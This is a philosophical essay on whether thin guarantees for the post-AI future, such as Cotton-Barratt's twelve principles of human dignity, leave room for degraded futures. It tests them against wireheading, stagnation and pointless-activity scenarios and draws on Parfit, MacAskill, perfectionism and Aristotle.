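# Perfectionist and virtue-ethical objections to minimal guarantees for the long-term future

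## What a minimal floor secures and which futures it allows

Some writers on the long-term future propose that, before or during the arrival of very powerful AI, humanity should give every person a short list of permanent protections and leave the rest of the future open. These protections form a floor that should hold whatever else happens. A thin guarantee secures survival, safety, resources and basic liberties without defining what makes a life good. A thick guarantee also secures particular goods, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement or the exercise of judgement.

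Perfectionists hold that some activities, states and relationships are good whether or not anyone desires or enjoys them. They and many philosophers in Aristotle's tradition doubt that a minimal floor is enough. They object that humanity could meet all of the floor's requirements and still end up with drugged contentment, a stagnant culture, or busy lives that achieve nothing. In this report, a degraded future is one that meets the floor's requirements but, by the objector's standard, loses most of what makes life worth living. People with a different standard may find nothing missing.

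A floor limits trade-offs in a way that an ordinary policy goal does not. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), a preprint about economic value after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can do), restricts how far gains elsewhere can compensate for one person's fall below the floor. A society could build in this restriction as a hard limit, a veto, a steep penalty, or lexicographic priority, which means securing the floor first and weighing other benefits only afterwards.

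### Why some people want a floor now

Part of the case for a minimal floor comes from a worry about bargaining power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and so cannot neglect people for long without failing. AI that replaces human labour removes this need and then weakens people's ability to steer, since people without wages have less to spend, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

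Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a rich economy. Under relative disempowerment, they stay comfortable, perhaps through a universal basic income, but lose their influence over where the economy goes. A guarantee of resources addresses absolute disempowerment fairly directly but does much less about relative disempowerment. The argument is a projection from incentives, and by their own figures labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. But a person who accepts the projection has a reason to want written guarantees while people still have something to bargain with.

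The other part of the case is that permanence may become feasible. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, give that AGI authority over military and police machines, and store copies of it in several places. From time to time it would reload the original AGI to check that later versions had not drifted. Rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, provided each could verify what the other's machines would obey. The same method would also preserve a badly drafted constitution. This danger is usually called lock-in, which means making a value or institution so durable that later generations cannot realistically change it.

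### The twelve principles

One example of a minimal floor is the "Principles for Human Dignity in the Age of AI", which Owen Cotton-Barratt published in *Human Dignity* (2025). The idea came from a May 2025 workshop on positive futures with AI, where David Dalrymple suggested that a simple set of protected rights might be desirable. Participants worked on the idea in a session there, and Cotton-Barratt later got Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write much of the wording. He put the draft aside for several months, then decided in December that the ideas deserved discussion but the text was not ready to serve as a manifesto. He therefore presented it, tongue in cheek, as a document from the future and published it with his own review, written as though the document were someone else's.

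| Group | Principle | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of Person | 1. Bodily Integrity | Rights over one's own body; no intervention without free and informed consent, where others can reasonably seek it |
| | 2. Mental Integrity | No non-consensual alteration or manipulation of thoughts, memories or mental processes |
| | 3. Epistemic Integrity | Beliefs based on truth; no deception by AI systems |
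| | 4. Cognitive Privacy | No surveillance or detailed inference of mental states without informed consent |
| | 5. Personal Property | Possessions that form an extension of the self |
| Wellbeing | 6. Material Security | A safe environment and, given abundance, resources sufficient for flourishing |
| | 7. Health | Medical care, mental health support and technologies that relieve preventable suffering |
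| | 8. Information and Education | Access to knowledge and to opportunities for learning |
| | 9. Connection and Community | Authentic relationships, membership in human communities and spaces for human-to-human contact |
| Autonomy & Agency | 10. Fundamental Freedoms | Movement, expression, assembly, association and freedom from unnecessary detention |
| | 11. Meaningful Choice | Decisions about one's own life that have real consequence |
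| | 12. Technological Self-Determination | A free choice, for each person and community, of how far to integrate with technology |

The preamble's aim is to preserve the conditions of dignity in whatever futures emerge, and the route Cotton-Barratt sketches ends in binding guarantees, although the word "permanent" does not occur in the text. The route would begin with more deliberation, followed by an open letter from civil society and then declarations by governments and AI companies. Laws, new governance mechanisms and clauses in AI companies' model specifications (the documents that set out how their systems should behave) would follow.

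He gives several reasons for keeping the list minimal. It could eventually take very few resources to uphold, although he concedes that material security and health care for all can only be aspirations at present. It should be less controversial than a full programme, because people and organisations might commit to it even if fear of getting it wrong would stop them from committing to anything more comprehensive. It also leaves the larger questions of what to do with the universe to our future and, he hopes, wiser selves. This attitude is close to William MacAskill's idea of viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as an intermediate state of society on track for a near-best future.

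His argument for urgency is less obvious. He argues that a credible guarantee would make people readier to cooperate during the transition to advanced AI, because much of what they fear about the future is the violation of something on this list. The guarantee can have this benefit only if it comes fairly soon. If the only purpose were to get the principles honoured eventually, he thinks one might reasonably trust later people to recognise their importance.

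Other proposed floors guarantee less or more than this one. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose negative human rights, or rights against interference, as a minimal set of principles for all AI systems, arguing that these rights are already widely accepted. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* adds protection from severe isolation or distress, as well as "agency floors" that include freedom from manipulation and a right of exit. Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do or be certain things, is more extensive still.

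### Rival accounts of a good life

Whether anything is missing above the floor depends on what makes a life good. Philosophers commonly sort theories of well-being, or what is good for the person living the life, into three families. Derek Parfit set out this division in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes his definitions but argues for a broader classification.

Hedonism holds that well-being consists only in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, measured a pleasure chiefly by its duration and intensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry tests hedonism with a choice between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient, faintly pleased oyster that lasts as long as one likes. A long enough oyster life would be better on Bentham's measure. Many people say they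 would refuse the oyster's life however long it lasted, though some hedonists accept it.

Preference satisfaction, which Parfit called desire fulfilment, holds that the best life for a person is the one that best fulfils their desires over its whole course. In the simple version, it doesn't matter what the desires are for.

According to the objective-list view, well-being consists in several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that benefit people whether or not they want them. People who lack these goods are worse off even if the lack never troubles them.

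Perfectionism concerns more than well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains that its subject is an excellent human life, which may require someone to sacrifice some of their own well-being. It comes in two kinds. Human-nature perfectionism explains the goods as the development of capacities central to human nature, with rationality the usual example, so it needs an account of human nature that can support this explanation. Objective-goods perfectionism identifies the goods without deriving them from human nature, so it needs some explanation of why these things count and others do not. Both can allow many different good lives, because an athlete and a scholar may develop different capacities, and friendship and understanding may have no common measure. Under both, a way of living does not become valuable because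 someone wholeheartedly embraces it.

Virtue ethics starts from character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as a deeply settled disposition to notice, feel, choose and act well, for the right reasons. Virtue requires practical wisdom, which is the understanding, gained only through experience, of what matters in a situation and how to secure it. Aristotelians connect the virtues to eudaimonia, or flourishing, which means living well as a whole and includes virtuous activity. They regard a life devoted to physical pleasure or getting rich as wasted, even if the person living it is content. Aristotle added that flourishing also requires external goods, which depend on luck. A minimal floor could supply at least some of these goods.

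### Three test futures

Suppose now that everyone has the full set of twelve principles, honestly enforced, and consider three invented futures.

In the first, most adults choose wireheading, which means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain, without the activities that normally bring it. Each is fully and accurately informed beforehand, takes time to think, and then gets an implant that produces strong, steady pleasure for centuries. They stop reading, working and visiting one another, and machines feed and clean them.

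Principles 1 and 2 forbid only alterations without consent, and these people have consented. Nobody has deceived them, so principle 3 holds. Food, medicine and libraries remain available to them, which is all that principles 6 to 8 require, since access to knowledge does not oblige anyone to learn. A person in chronic distress might even claim the implant under principle 7, as a technology that relieves preventable suffering. They also still have the freedoms in principle 10, though they do not use them.

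Principle 12 entitles each person to choose any position between turning back the clock and "embracing radical enhancement", so a state that banned the implant would violate it. An objector can reply that a device which shrinks what a person does is no enhancement, but that reply needs a standard for what improves a human being, which a thin guarantee does not contain. The same principle also gives communities a right, though this offers the objector only limited help. Cotton-Barratt sees the tension between the two entitlements and resolves it, with some discomfort, by letting people choose what they like while accepting that some choices are incompatible with staying in some communities. A town could then exclude wireheads, but it could not stop its citizens from leaving to become wireheads.

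Consent becomes a harder problem once the implant is in. Removing it would also intervene in the body and alter the mind, so principles 1 and 2 require the wirehead's consent, which the wirehead is unlikely to give. Principle 1 has an exception for cases in which others cannot reasonably seek consent, but principle 2 has none. Forethought also raises the possibility that people will one day edit their own preferences precisely, and may choose preferences that resist change, such as a preference for keeping that very preference. A wirehead who did this would have given up the freedom to reconsider in a single valid decision.

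The second future is comfortable stagnation, a lasting halt in the growth of knowledge, art, moral understanding or human capacities. People in it are healthy, sociable and free, and the stagnation doesn't bother them much. They have good schools and learn the old books well, but for thousands of years nobody has written anything that a reader from the first century of that period would find new.

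This future passes more easily than wireheading does, because the principles protect individuals and stagnation is a condition of a whole civilisation over time. Principle 8 gives every child access to what humanity already knows but doesn't require anyone to add to it. Principle 10 lets anyone publish a heresy, and it is satisfied even if nobody has one to publish. Principle 12 protects a world in which every community freely settles on the same old technology. Principles 8 and 10 would count against a halt brought about by a censor, so the floor does exclude the more familiar, enforced kind of stagnation.

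The floor may not prevent a generation from entrenching its moral views by designing successors who share them. Forethought raises this possibility, pointing out that people will probably be able to choose the preferences of the beings they create, perhaps including their biological children. Principle 2 forbids altering a human mind without consent, but a mind that its makers shaped before it existed has arguably not been altered. The twelve principles don't mention having or designing children. Cotton-Barratt notices that a right to have children is missing and wonders whether the omission was deliberate, since exponential population growth could undermine the other guarantees.

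In the third future, people are busy but their efforts are pointless. They hold jobs, sit on committees, train for tournaments and compete for promotions. AI systems make every important decision, do all the research and produce everything people need, and would do so equally well without any of this human activity.

Principle 11 bears on this case, and whether the future passes depends on what its people know and how broadly the principle is read. If the committees believe that they run the water supply while a machine discards their votes, principle 11 expressly rules out the illusion of control and principle 3 rules out the deception. If everyone knows the arrangement, the future passes on a narrow reading, because the opening words of principle 11 concern decisions about one's own life, and these people do decide whom to marry, where to live and which tournament to enter. But the principle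 also requires that human choices "genuinely shape outcomes", and a broad reading of those words would rule out this world along with the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The overlap may not be a coincidence, since Cotton-Barratt thanks both Kulveit and Douglas for contributing to the original ideas. Even the broad reading secures only that choices have effects, which may be true of a man who devotes sixty years to a stamp-sorting league and really decides who wins it.

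The list is not uniformly thin. Principle 11 treats agency as something a person should have, even if being managed would be more pleasant. Principle 9 protects human-to-human contact in particular and refers to social bonds "that create meaning", which is a claim about value. Someone who prefers an artificial companion gets no equivalent protection. A defender of thinness could try to justify principle 9 on neutral grounds, since most people want company and isolation harms health, but the wording claims more than that. Principle 9 also poses a problem for the wireheading future, because if nearly everyone has an implant, the few who refused have a right to community but hardly anyone to share it with. Both principles may do little in practice, because these are the two that Cotton-Barratt finds vague. He is not certain what principle 9 means, and he would treat both as guides rather than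 hard rules.

### Permission, displacement and obstruction

A hedonist might rank the wireheading future above the present day, and someone who equates well-being with satisfied preferences need not object to any of the three futures if the inhabitants want what they have. People who do see degradation can mean three things by "the floor allows this", and each calls for different evidence and a different remedy.

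The permission charge is that a world can meet the floor and still be degraded. The test futures support this, at least for wireheading and voluntary stagnation. By itself, the objection is mild, since building codes also permit ugly houses and are no worse as protection against fire. It counts against a floor only if someone offers the floor as a complete account of what to aim for, and Cotton-Barratt explicitly offers his as a minimum that leaves the larger questions for later.

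Proponents of the displacement objection say that the floor would draw effort away from anything higher. This is a prediction about people and institutions, so reading the twelve principles cannot settle it. Cotton-Barratt remarks that with the principles guaranteed "things might seem pretty good" even to people who did not know the details. He means this as an advantage, since relief makes cooperation easier, but relief might also leave few people interested in asking what the future is for. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in AI research. Work that only steers systems away from harm, they argue, leaves a large region of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe", with nothing to draw a system towards what is good for people. They compare this work with that of twentieth-century psychologists, who became skilled at diagnosing illness but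 found that their measures could not describe a good life. The comparison can also support the floor's defenders, because psychology later widened its scope. Laukkonen and colleagues want the positive aim in addition to the safety work, and warn that it becomes paternalistic if users do not set it for themselves.

The most serious of the three charges is obstruction, the claim that the floor would forbid the measures that could prevent or reverse degradation. The twelve principles would still allow many measures, including schools that teach children to want more than comfort, public money for art and science, honest argument, and communities with demanding rules of membership. Perfectionists have their own reasons to prefer such methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on perfectionism observes that many of the goods in question require self-direction, and that nobody can compel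 another person to develop all her capacities or to take part in a valuable relationship. The floor therefore blocks mainly coercive remedies, many of which would fail anyway. Wireheading is the exception, because argument cannot help a person whose preferences no longer respond to it, and principles 1, 2 and 12 exclude the two measures that might work, a ban beforehand and removal afterwards.

Permanence makes this worse. If the floor were ordinary law, a later generation that regretted principle 12 could amend it. Under the arrangement Forethought describes, the guardian of the text would keep consulting a copy of itself from the founding, so even the meaning of "alteration" or "enhancement" would remain what it was for the founders. The same essay suggests that a worldwide commitment to minimal moral norms could itself lead to more thorough lock-in, though it gives no example of how. Allowing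 amendment would weaken the objection, but it would also reduce the confidence that, for Cotton-Barratt, makes a floor worth agreeing on early.

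## Why perfectionists and objective-list theorists find a thin floor insufficient

The permission charge needs an account of what people in the three test futures have lost. Perfectionists and objective-list theorists can give one as an argument in steps:

1. Some things make a life good, or a world better, whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them.
2. A future could lack most of these goods while everyone in it was safe, free and satisfied.
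3. The lack would make that future much worse than it could have been, even if its people did very well in other respects.
4. Such a future would meet a floor built on safety, liberty and satisfaction just as fully as a future rich in these goods.
5. People who judge the future by that floor alone will therefore miss the loss.
6. A guarantee meant to hold permanently should not leave a loss of this size undetected.
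7. So a thin floor is insufficient.

Hedonists and people who equate well-being with satisfied preferences reject step 1. Others may accept steps 1 through 5 but reject step 6, because they regard the floor as only a minimum.

Step 4 is nearly true by definition, but actual proposals are less clear-cut. The twelve principles do not guarantee satisfaction, which is included in the argument only to consider the floor in its most favourable form. The principles also secure some things that objective-list theorists value. In *The Desirability of the Good*, Reichlin (2025) gives health, knowledge, autonomy, achievement, friendship and aesthetic experience as typical entries on an objective list. A floor with medical care and basic liberties helps secure health and autonomy, but it offers only access to knowledge and friendship.

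### What puts a good on the list

Step 1 needs a reason to think that these things are good. Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, names knowledge, moral virtue, aesthetic appreciation and the achievement of difficult goals among the goods that perfectionists have historically defended. Perfectionists in his broad sense just list such goods, while those in his narrower sense, the human-nature perfectionists, say that each good develops fundamental human capacities to a high degree.

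On the narrower account, the wireheads live badly because they don't use their capacities to reason, plan and care for others. The stagnant civilisation is harder to fault on this account, because its people learn the old books well and so may develop their reason about as fully as their ancestors did. A perfectionist who objects that nobody there discovers anything new may have to value discovery for its own sake, which fits the objective-goods version better.

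Critics of the broad version ask why these goods are on the list and others are not. One answer is that every theory has to stop explaining somewhere. Hedonists have little to say about why pleasure is good, so it seems unfair to demand more from a theory with several basic goods. Reichlin thinks this leaves too much to intuition and proposes a test instead. A good belongs on the list if it meets five conditions:

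- most people want it most of the time
- most people who get it welcome it, even if they had not wanted it before
- the satisfaction it gives is lasting
- people who have overlooked its benefit can come to appreciate it
- people miss it deeply when they lose it, even if they hardly noticed it while they had it

Friendship passes Reichlin's test because shy people who did not want it often find, once somebody persuades them to try it, that it improves their lives. Revenge fails because its satisfaction soon fades. Health shows why the last condition is needed, since healthy people seldom take pleasure in their health until they fall ill. Reichlin keeps his theory separate from preference satisfaction by treating these reactions as evidence that something is good, not as what makes it good.

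The wireheading future is a problem for this test. Nearly everyone there wants the implant, enjoys it for centuries and would miss it badly, while few of them want friends. If the five conditions apply to whoever happens to be alive, the implant passes and friendship may not. Reichlin could reply that pleasure alone is unlikely to give the lasting sense of completeness he requires. He also grounds desirability in basic features of human nature, and could say that the wireheads' reactions are no longer evidence of those features. Either way, the evidence has to come from people whose reactions nobody has engineered. That is a reason to draw up the list early, although an early list would also preserve any mistakes in how people react now.

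One difficulty with basing perfectionism on human nature is that people are characteristically good at deceiving rivals and nursing grudges, yet nobody thinks that developing these talents to a high degree makes a life go well. Philosophers call this the wrong-properties objection, and Gwen Bradford defends perfectionism against a sophisticated version of it in *Problems for Perfectionism* (2016). Other critics argue that perfectionists arrive at a plausible list of goods only by using that list to decide which capacities count. If so, the theory of human nature doesn't give the list the independent support it was supposed to provide.

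Prinzing, in *Explanatory perfectionism*, uses the appeal to human nature differently. He argues that hedonism, preference satisfaction and objective-list theories are accounts of which properties make something good for a person, and that perfectionism is best understood as explaining why those properties do so. This may save the appeal to human nature as an explanation, but it makes perfectionism less useful for drafting a guarantee. If fulfilling human nature could explain why pleasure is good as readily as why knowledge is good, drafters could not use it to decide which of the two to protect.

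These objections are a bigger problem for drafting a thick guarantee than for the complaint about the thin one. Someone who doesn't know what makes friendship good can still be confident that the wireheads lost something by giving it up. But anyone writing a permanent list has to decide whether to include religion, play and virtue, which Reichlin says objective-list theorists dispute, and confidence about friendship won't settle those cases.

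### Happiness machines and the opposite mistake

Step 2 is easy to overlook because rival theories of well-being rarely conflict in practice today. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) attributes this agreement to two facts. People can usually help others by giving them money, education or medical care, which are useful on any theory. Friendship, knowledge and the other supposed objective goods also tend to make people feel better. A very advanced civilisation could design beings for whom neither fact held.

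One example is a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings who have no meaningful autonomy or growth. An objective-list theorist might think this future had lost almost everything of value. The case is more extreme than wireheading, because a wirehead once had another life and chose to leave it. The objection to it also requires no argument about consent. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experience they like, raises the same question for a single person.

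Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe the reverse mistake. A civilisation might devote itself to achievement, understanding, beauty and company when only conscious experience mattered. Hedonists would see this as a tremendous waste of resources that could have supported happiness machines. A thick guarantee could make this waste compulsory by permanently reserving a share of all resources for difficult and only moderately pleasant activities. Their example therefore supports step 2 but not a thick guarantee. They also say that there is often no safe option that most reasonable moral views would rate as great.

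Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider "easygoing liberalism", a view close to that of the thin floor's defenders. Easygoing liberals want people to live as they choose and don't much mind what they choose, so they regard abundance and individual freedom as basically enough. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" that would suit them, in which a hundred billion people at a time are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, while science advances and the natural world is restored. This is better than anything the twelve principles require. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even this future could fall far short because of a flaw its inhabitants would not notice. It might ban the most valuable goods as unnatural, or consist almost wholly of identical lives, and people could still be content because their preferences had been designed that way.

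### Whether the loss can outweigh the gains

An objector who shows that something is missing must also show that its absence matters enough. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) defends the boldest claim of this kind in response to a puzzle about population. Suppose that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of whatever makes life worth living. Then, compared with a world of ten billion people who all live extremely well, some vastly larger population would be better even if every life in it was barely worth living, because enough small amounts add up to more than any fixed total. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In Z, his version of the larger world, nobody ever suffers, but people have only "muzak and potatoes".

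Parfit thinks that Z repels us both because each life is barely worth living and because most of the good things in life have gone. To separate these reasons, he imagines a version of Z in which everyone has one of the best experiences or activities once in a lifetime and muzak and potatoes for the rest. He finds the claim that this world is better than the smaller one less repugnant, but still hard to believe. He concludes that we are partly concerned about the disappearance of certain things from the world, beyond what each life is worth to the person who lives it. He counts the best kinds of creative activity, aesthetic experience and relationships between people among the best things in life.

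Parfit then uses this concern to block one of the arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument moves through a long series of worlds. At many of the steps, the best-off people lose a little while an equally large and much worse-off group gains far more, so each of these steps looks like an improvement. He supposes that Mozart's music is also lost in the first such step, Haydn's in the next, and then Venice and Verona. A perfectionist can claim that the loss of Mozart's music makes the first step a change for the worse, despite its great net benefit to the people affected.

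The same claim would support step 3. Billions of people could gain comfort and security in a degraded future, and the change could still be for the worse because it destroyed some of the best things in life. The analogy is imperfect, since Parfit compares populations of different sizes and a floor does not fix how many people there will be. But his distinction between the two reasons still applies. People in a degraded future may have lives that are very much worth living by their own standards, in which case only the second reason, the loss of the best things, counts against that future.

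Parfit sees two serious problems with his own proposal. The first is that nobody should rank preventing great suffering wholly below creating great art. He sets this aside because his imagined worlds contain no such suffering. The second is that the good things in life form a fairly smooth range. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are not far below Haydn, and the range continues down to muzak. It is hard to believe that the best has more value than any amount of the nearly best, and absurd to reject a great benefit to the worst-off to save a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*. Parfit admits that his view sometimes seems crazy to him, but he does not know how else to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

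A perfectionist could make the weaker claim that the best things count for more by some finite amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on perfectionism finds this more plausible but points out that it no longer blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, since a large enough quantity of lesser goods will always outweigh the best ones. The weaker claim also limits the objection to a degraded future, because enough centuries of comfort for enough people would make up for even a very large loss.

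Perfectionism also gives less protection against miserable futures than Parfit's examples suggest. Venkatesh (2020), in *Repugnance and Perfection*, observes that a life can be barely worth living without being drab. People might enjoy art, friendship and achievement but have a chronic illness painful enough to cancel most of the benefit. They would still have all the best things in life, and a large enough population of them would probably produce more and better art than a smaller, healthier one. Venkatesh therefore concludes that perfectionism counts against replacing excellent lives with drab ones but may favour replacing them with a larger number of excellent, painful ones. A perfectionist who finds the second exchange unacceptable has a reason to want medical care and the relief of suffering in the floor, whatever else they would add.

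### How much one missing good spoils the rest

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a different reason to expect large losses: the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that a very low score on any one greatly lowers the total. Economists call such factors complements, because each is worth more when the others are present. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), the collected series that includes the essay, gives an example with six factors, which score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

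Their toy model multiplies five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the product averages 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile, which stands for the best feasible future in this model, scores about 0.48. The 75th-percentile future therefore achieves about 7 per cent of what is feasible.

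The model can also be used to compare floors, although Moorhouse and MacAskill do not use it this way and the arithmetic below is not theirs. A thin guarantee might keep three factors, say safety, liberty and satisfaction, above 0.5 and leave the other two to chance, while a thick guarantee would keep all five above 0.5. A factor spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 averages 0.75, and one left to chance averages 0.5, so the thin guarantee gives an average product of 0.75³ × 0.5², or about 0.105. The table also shows the results if value is the average of the five scores instead of their product.

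| Guarantee | Mean value, factors multiplied | Lowest possible value, multiplied | Mean value, factors averaged | Lowest possible value, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Thin: three factors above 0.5 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Thick: all five above 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.031 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If the factors multiply, the thin guarantee more than triples the expected value of the future, but the future could still be worth almost nothing, because either unprotected factor can fall to nearly zero. The last two protections add more expected value than the first three (0.132 versus 0.074). If value is the average of the factors, the future is worth at least 0.30 under the thin guarantee, and the last two protections add less than the first three. The objection to a thin floor is therefore strong if objective goods and the floor's own goods are complements, and much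 weaker if a surplus of one can make up for a shortage of another.

Even if the goods are complements, the size of the loss depends on the scale. Taking the fifth root of each product does not change how futures rank, and a zero on any factor still makes the total zero. But the means become 0.40 with no guarantee, 0.58 with a thin one and 0.74 with a thick one, and a top-quartile future achieves about 59 per cent of the best feasible value instead of 7 per cent. Someone can therefore believe that no amount of safety can replace friendship without accepting the larger losses calculated from the original products.

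Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to measure how good futures are, and objectors can use the same gambles to check how strongly they hold their view. On this definition, which sets near-term extinction at zero, the best future is more than twice as good as a comfortable one if an even chance of the best future or extinction is better than a guaranteed comfortable future. Anyone who accepts the original toy model should therefore trade a guaranteed top-quartile future for an 8 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 92 per cent chance of extinction. Many people who dislike the wireheading future would still refuse a gamble like that, which suggests they do not think that future loses almost all possible value.

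The evidence for multiplication is also weak. The essay compares the future to the life of someone for whom everything goes well apart from chronic pain or severe depression. It suggests that this person's well-being may be much closer to that of someone with a median life than to that of someone with an exceptionally good one. This is plausible, but few people consider a median life nearly worthless, so the comparison supports a heavy discount rather than a near-total loss. Assuming that the factors are independent may also make the thin floor look less valuable than it is. People who are safe, educated and free may be more likely to seek knowledge and friendship, so guarantees on the first three factors could raise the other two. The wireheading future shows that this need not happen, but not how often it would fail to happen.

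MacAskill thinks that improving the futures in which we survive could gain much more than preventing catastrophe. He illustrates this with figures close to his own views. Suppose we have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and the future is worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one if we do. Removing the whole risk of catastrophe would then gain 2 per cent of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. He is unsure whether anyone can bring about the larger gain, and he thinks that committing to a particular vision of the future today would be "a great mistake", so his view gives little support to anyone who wants to make a thick list permanent.

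### Which perfectionists want a thicker floor

A perfectionist who accepts the argument as far as step 5 still has to decide what to ask for. A floor gives everyone the same minimum, which suits some versions of perfectionism better than others.

Threshold perfectionists make the simplest demand, since they think a person needs only enough of certain goods to live well. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry connects this view with objective-goods perfectionism. If the aim is a successful life, a reasonable share of friendship, knowledge and aesthetic experience may be enough. A drafter could try to write those shares into a guarantee alongside food and shelter. Venkatesh gives Parfit's later view a similar form for whole populations. On this version, once a population has enough of the best things, a change that removes all or nearly all of them cannot be an improvement if it brings only higher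 or more equal welfare.

Egalitarian perfectionists also have reasons to want a universal guarantee. Spinoza held that the most important goods, such as understanding, are non-competitive, so one person's gain takes nothing from others and may help them. The British philosopher T. H. Green argued that inequality hinders the development of the rich as well as the poor. On his view, a guarantee that left large differences of power in place would be inadequate even for the most powerful.

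Maximising perfectionists think a threshold sets the goal too low. The Encyclopedia entry draws on Hurka (1993) to describe a version in which everyone should pursue the greatest development of all human beings at all times. On this view, a gifted person who stops at a respectable level falls short because she was capable of much more. Maximisers might support a thick floor as an efficient way to raise the total, but they would oppose it wherever the same resources could achieve more if used above the floor.

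Some perfectionists give greater achievements extra weight, so that an improvement from 99 to 100 on a scale of excellence counts for more than one from 9 to 10. Thomas Nagel comes close to this view when he argues that fostering the best matters as much as spreading what is "merely good enough", and he accepts the unequal levels of education and accomplishment that this requires. People with this view would want to protect conservatories, observatories and long, demanding apprenticeships. A list of what each person is owed is poorly suited to protecting them, because everyone could receive everything on the list even if all these institutions closed.

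Friedrich Nietzsche's perfectionism threatens the idea of a universal floor. On the traditional reading, the excellence of a few great figures such as Goethe has absolute weight and everyone else counts for nothing. Andrew Huddleston offers a more generous reading, in which people have no innate worth but can earn it by contributing to a great culture, directly or indirectly. On this reading, it is better to sweep Beethoven's floor than to be comfortable and free in a decadent society, even for someone who would prefer the comfort. A Nietzschean could therefore reject Cotton-Barratt's whole list, including its title, because it promises dignity to people who have done nothing to deserve it. Health, material comfort and the other things the list secures matter to the Nietzschean mainly because they keep potential contributors alive and able to work.

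This view is very hard to accept in full. It gives suffering almost no weight of its own, and it could justify using slaves to build pyramids if the pyramids were great enough. Its line between greatness and mere relief is also rather arbitrary, since the eradication of smallpox relieved an enormous amount of suffering and was one of the great cooperative and scientific achievements of the twentieth century. But someone who rejects Nietzsche's ranking may still give some weight to the thought that a civilisation should amount to more than the comfort of its members. Even a little weight is a reason to avoid futures that offer only shallow pleasure, and to prefer ones that do well on both happiness and achievement. It is also a reason to look for talented people who never get the chance to develop, which most defenders of a thin floor could happily support.

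Parfit tries to defend his view against the charge of elitism. He defines elitists as those who think the condition of the best-off matters most, which he considers morally monstrous, whereas perfectionists care about the best things in life, whoever enjoys them. Hurka adds that perfectionists' politics depend on which goods they include on their list. Some versions of the theory have been hostile to equality or liberty, while others have favoured both, and anyone who counts self-direction as a good has a perfectionist reason to protect freedom.

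Parfit's distinction answers only part of the charge. In his series of worlds, the step that loses Mozart's music would also bring large gains to people who are much worse off. Keeping the music denies them those gains, whatever the perfectionist's motive. A perfectionist can avoid asking the worst-off people to make this sacrifice by giving the thin guarantee lexicographic priority over Mozart and everything else on the longer list.

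## The Aristotelian objection that flourishing must be lived, not supplied

A longer list of guaranteed goods could, in principle, satisfy perfectionists who object that some goods are missing. If a degraded future lacks friendship and knowledge, the guarantee could be expanded to include both. Many virtue ethicists would still object, because they think living well consists in what people do and what they become by doing it, which nobody else can provide for them.

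A fourth invented future shows the difference. Everyone wears an earpiece through which an AI adviser tells them when to apologise, how much to lend a friend and when to stand up to a bully. People nearly always follow the advice, so they behave admirably. They also have close friends and know a great deal. An objective-list theorist would say their lives contain most of the usual goods, except perhaps autonomy and achievement. An Aristotelian would say that they behave well but lack virtue, because the judgement behind their actions comes from the adviser.

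The two complaints overlap, since nobody can hand over autonomy or achievement either, but they differ on stagnation. People in the stagnant civilisation discover nothing new, yet they may raise children, settle quarrels and govern themselves with great wisdom. An Aristotelian might find little wrong with their lives, though someone who values discovery will think they have lost a lot.

### From function to flourishing

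The argument behind this view comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC. Nearly everyone agrees, he observes, that the highest good we can achieve by acting is happiness, or eudaimonia, but they disagree about what it is. To get a more definite answer he asks whether human beings have a function:

1. If something has a function, its good lies in performing that function well, as a flute-player's does.
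2. Carpenters and tanners have functions, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so a human being presumably has one too.
3. This function must be peculiar to humans. Plants also feed and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive, which leaves the active life of the part of us that reasons or can follow reason.
4. A good lyre-player does what any lyre-player does, but does it well, which means with the excellence that suits the activity.
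5. The human good is therefore activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

Step 2 is weak because a hand has a function within a body, and a carpenter has one because people want furniture, but neither fact shows that a whole human being has a function. Step 3 has the same problem as human-nature perfectionism, since elaborate deceit is also peculiar to humans. Step 5 moves from what makes someone a good human being to what is good for that person, but the two can differ, since courage can get a person killed.

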